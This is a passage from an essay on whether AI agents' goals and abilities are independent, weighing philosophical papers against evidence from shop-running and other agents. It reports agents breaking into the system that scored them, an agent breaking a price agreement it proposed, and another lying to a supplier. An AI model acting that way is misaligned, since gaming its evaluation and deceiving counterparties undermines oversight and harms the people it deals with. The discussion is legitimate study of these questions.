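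An agent can also keep its goal but use less than its full ability to pursue it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use the abilities they have. They tested the separate skills that a task requires, estimated how well a model with those skills should do, and compared that with its actual performance. Most of the models fell short, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. Similarly, Claudius could search the web and order drinks, but it didn't make the roughly $85 it could have earned on the Irn-Bru.

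Results from these older models are weak evidence of how firmly the newest ones hold a goal. The rise in Vending-Bench earnings suggests that agents now stay on task much longer, since an agent that stopped pursuing its goal in March would have little money in December.

### Could an agent question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a truly general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. They are criticizing an argument that AI might destroy humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

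In their view, the premises are both plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon argue against the obvious repair, which is to say that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. They say today's chess and Go programs are superhuman but harmless because they can't consider anything beyond the board, as a dangerous program would have to. They imagine a far stronger Go program that considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its chances. If it can recognize that electricity and bank robbery are relevant to winning, they see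 no reason why it couldn't also recognize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between these two kinds of reasoning is arbitrary.

Language-model agents can have both kinds of thought, so they make a better test than a Go program. The agents that broke into Hugging Face looked beyond their tasks to the system that scored them, and Opus 4.6 looked beyond its shop and concluded that the shop was simulated. The wider view did not lead the agents in either case to give up an objectionable course of action. These models know a great deal about ethics, and any of them could explain why people should keep their promises, but Sol still broke a price agreement it had proposed.

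This is evidence against the claim that an agent able to reflect on its goal will revise it for the better. It doesn't refute the claim, because none of these agents is superintelligent, and an agent that can reflect may not have done so. Claudius's refusal to sell harmful items gives Müller and Cannon some support, because the agent put an ethical rule above profit. But Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such requests, so the refusal need not have come from reasoning about whether profit was a worthy goal.

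### Judging a goal by itself

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that this would lead it to change the goal. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would still judge both goals by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal.

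He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promise to keep 10¹⁷ paperclips safe if it does. The maximiser would then agree, because changing its goal would preserve more paperclips than refusing.

Häggström also answers the question about the Go program. A superintelligent machine could consider the thought that killing everyone is bad and might reject it, just as it might reject the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false if killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. His answer assumes there is no objective standard of good and bad that would motivate the machine, and he admits that the possibility of such a standard leaves some questions open.

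Dung considers that possibility in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence would know them, it seems to follow that it would act morally. Dung replies that these philosophers are making a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. They say that a professor of ethics who doesn't care about ethics isn't really making moral judgements. They would have to say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, but that would not make the machine any safer.

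The shop agents support Dung's distinction between moral understanding and motivation, but they fit Häggström's picture of a goal poorly. In that picture, a machine whose final goal was profit would resist attempts to weaken that goal, but Claudius gave in to almost anyone who asked nicely. Häggström could reply, as he argues elsewhere in the paper, that a machine which drops its goal for a worthier one never had the first as its final goal. By that reasoning, profit was never Claudius's final goal. It was a job Claudius had accepted as an assistant, and its other inclinations took priority whenever they were stronger.

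An instruction in words usually works more like an order to an employee than like the objective function of an ideal optimiser. An agent's abandoning the order doesn't show that intelligent systems revise their final goals, and its following the order doesn't show that a superintelligence could have any final goal whatsoever.

Dung thinks critics of orthogonality would have to show that some abilities can't exist, or can't be learned, without particular goals. He points out that reinforcement learning can train a system to maximise almost any reward function, including a silly one, and he takes the reward function to determine the system's goal. The CoinRun agent shows that it doesn't always do so, since the agent learned to run to the right although it was rewarded for reaching the coin. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from any reward function.

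### Values that come with the skills

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the kind of argument that Dung asks for. In animals, he says, knowledge and values evolved together, because an animal needs to notice what matters for its survival and ignore nearly everything else. A bitter taste is both a prediction that a berry is poisonous and a reason to spit it out. Without values to mark what is relevant, an intelligent system would have to consider every possible sequence of events. Even chess, with about 30 moves to choose from and 60 turns in a game, allows

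30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, and the real world is far less orderly than chess.

A language model avoids this explosion by writing the continuations that its training makes plausible. Heylighen argues that it learned what is plausible from people's writing, which mostly reflects ordinary morality, so it absorbed their values along with their knowledge. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it may propose better machinery or new materials, but it won't propose making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that they have no drive of their own to dominate anyone.

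His account explains Project Vend well. Claudius was told to make money, but it behaved like the polite assistants in its training, and Anthropic says that its models made decisions more like "a friend who just wants to be nice" than like a business. The same training seems to have produced both the skill of talking to customers and the habit of pleasing them.

The later shops are harder for Heylighen to explain. A plausible next step can be unethical, because human writing contains many cartels, bluffs and broken promises. A story about three rival traders who agree on a price may well continue with one of them cheating. He recognises that an agent might choose unethical means to a user's goal, and expects developers to use further training to prevent obvious wrongs such as blackmail. Opus 4.8's behaviour suggests that training can help, but Fable 5, which appeared soon afterwards, lied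 to a supplier.

Heylighen's calculation also doesn't show that an intelligent system's sense of relevance must be humane. Stockfish doesn't examine 10⁸⁸ games. It chooses which lines to examine using an evaluation that contains only knowledge of what wins at chess, and no human ethics. An intelligent system therefore needs some sense of what is relevant to its goal, which supports Garfinkel's view that goals and skills form together. Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that only human writing has so far taught a machine to cope with the open one. That is true of today's language models, but they learned from human writing to imitate villains as well as assistants.
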